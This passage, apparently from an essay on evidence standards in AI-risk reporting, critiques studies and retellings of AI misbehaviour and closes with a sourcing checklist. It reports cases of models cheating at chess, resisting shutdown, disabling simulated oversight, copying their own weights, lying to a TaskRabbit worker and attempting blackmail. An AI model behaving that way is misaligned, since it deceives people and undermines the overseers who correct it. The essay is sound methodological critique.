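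They also found that people left out caveats when citing sources. For example, Apollo Research opened a blog post on whether models recognise tests by warning that the analysis was less rigorous than in its published papers, but other people widely cited the post as firmer evidence than it was.

Reporting how often a behavior occurred helps only if the behavior is sensibly defined. In one study, language models played chess against a much stronger program, and the researchers reported how often the models cheated. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accepted this as good evidence. But the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A model that played badly could therefore have been counted as cheating.

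In the more alarming tests, researchers often give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. One proposal for a simple control is to tell the model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If it wavers just as much over desserts, the shutdown result may reflect confusion about instructions more than a wish to survive.

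A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, but replied that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, since anyone can get a model to misbehave by telling it to. They matter less for showing that a model is capable of something sophisticated, and less still for testing a claim that a model always follows its rules, because one genuine exception refutes that claim.

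This reply is logically sound, but an exception can still mislead people about how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, and several testers run it 10,000 times between them. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will see the misbehaviour. If they publish only that run, readers can't distinguish this model from one that misbehaves in half its runs.

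Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The call may be an honest mistake, and only a pattern of such calls would show that the player cheats. The two sides are therefore mostly answering different questions, and testers can satisfy both by publishing the exception and the number of attempts.

The same reply argued that it is unfair to blame researchers when journalists exaggerate, and suggested that the people who wrote up the TaskRabbit test had no idea it would become famous. That suggestion is probably right about the first such story. But after several years of headlines about scheming machines, testers can expect a striking example to circulate without its context, so they can put the most important condition in the same sentence as the result.

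The two sides disagree most about language. Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", because a model can play many characters and has no single identity. The other side replied that a character can have beliefs and aims, and that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant. Avoiding these words would also make the papers harder for outsiders to read. The choice of words matters less if researchers also publish what the model wrote and did, as ARC Evals did for the TaskRabbit test. The published transcript omits some of the prompt, so Summerfield and colleagues were only partly right that the test's prompts and transcript were not public.

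They also considered two objections based on urgency. The first is that models improve so quickly that careful studies are out of date when they appear. They accepted that some results should come out early but thought the field had gone too far towards speed. The second is that weaker evidence should be enough when the danger is catastrophic. They answered that letting the stakes affect how strong the evidence looks leads to groupthink. A government can avoid this by deciding that weak evidence of a very serious danger justifies precautions, while still describing the evidence as weak.

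### How reviews grade evidence

The two main reviews of 2026 both try to keep these judgements apart. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on emerging risks "uneven". They say some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, have robust empirical evidence, while the evidence for others comes from modelling, theory and laboratory studies. Their wording usually shows where a finding came from, though they don't grade each one. For example, they write that models "disabled simulated oversight mechanisms" after being told to reach a goal at all costs, and that a model copied weights "represented to it as its own". Many news reports about o1 left out both conditions.

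Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) grade studies explicitly in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with an insufficient mark on any of these points could only count as "speculative", and one with mostly cautionary marks as "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on its findings.

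No property reached "highly plausible". Strategic deception and reward hacking were "weakly plausible", and autonomous replication was "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted. Uuk and colleagues stress that these grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and that weak evidence is no reason to do nothing. They also acknowledge that they chose studies partly for their influence, so striking results are probably over-represented, as they are in the anthologies of anecdotes.

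A grade depends on the rules for awarding it, and a reader who sees only the final grade cannot tell how easily it could change. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably, for example by recognising that they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues rate the same property "weakly implausible", because the studies could not distinguish a model's knowledge of its own situation from memorised text. They say that stricter scoring would have made the rating "highly implausible" and more generous scoring would have made it "weakly plausible".

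Bengio and colleagues also cover only evidence published before December 2025, and Uuk and colleagues cover only models available by mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues found that the 19 studies they reviewed were weakest on whether results would hold outside the laboratory. The incidents of 2026, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, are the kind of evidence those studies lacked.

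### What the stories suggest about the field

People both inside and outside AI research have told the tank story as fact, so it may not show that AI researchers are especially careless about facts. Minsky and Poggio, two of the field's best-known figures, told it without warning that it might be untrue, as did the lecturer at Rice University. Chemists, a philosopher and a blogger also told it as fact.

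People in the field also had doubts from early on. Pereira asked in 1994 whether the event had happened, and a 2003 technical report by David Gerhard called the story probably apocryphal. But doubting a story takes much less work than checking it, and *Detecting Tanks*, one of the first published attempts to trace this one, appeared 21 years after Pereira's question. Fredkin was alive and working in computing throughout, and nobody seems to have asked him before he volunteered his account.

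Other disciplines make similar mistakes. Economists still teach the Delhi cobra bounty, psychologists misreported Allport and Postman's study of rumour, and about one in six quotations in medical papers misstates its source in some way. That figure can't be compared directly with the 14 unqualified tellings of the tank story, because Branwen went looking for versions of a single doubtful tale, but it does suggest that AI researchers are not unusually careless. They have fewer records to check than doctors do, because they rely more on stories that nobody wrote down at the time.

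Sourcing has improved. Since 2018 researchers have published collections with named witnesses, and the companies and institutes involved in the 2026 incidents have released logs or dated reports. Later retellings are now weaker than the original records, because a headline, database entry or lecture slide may omit conditions that the record stated clearly.

### A checklist for writers and teachers

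1. Find the earliest record, read it, and cite that one. Rogero cited DeepMind's article about the boat race instead of OpenAI's post, and the targets became "powerups".
2. Say what kind of source the story has in the same sentence as the event. Dreyfus published the tank story twice in 1992, and "the legend of" appears in only one version.
3. Introduce an invented case as invented. Colonel Hamilton's warning about the drone would have worked just as well as a thought experiment, and he would not have had to withdraw it.
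4. Say whether the researchers caused the failure on purpose. People who leave this out turn the husky and wolf classifier into an accident.
5. Include the instructions the system received and the choices it had. News reports about o1 omitted "at all cost", and many about Claude's blackmail omitted that the testers had removed the gentler options.
6. Give the number of attempts, or say that it is unknown. The TaskRabbit lie comes from one published run.
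7. Name the system that failed. The copyright tag fooled an older classifier, while the neural network in the same study looked at the horse.
8. Keep what happened separate from the explanation. Thompson measured the effect of the unconnected cells in his circuit but only suggested a cause.
9. Check that the example fits the warning. The tank story is about badly collected data, so it is poor evidence that a machine will pursue the wrong goal.
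10. Count independent witnesses, not repetitions. The tank story has three reports in the AI Incident Database and no witness to the failure.
11. Open every reference again after the last edit. Topaz's chatbot added a nonexistent paper to a commentary whose references he had already checked.
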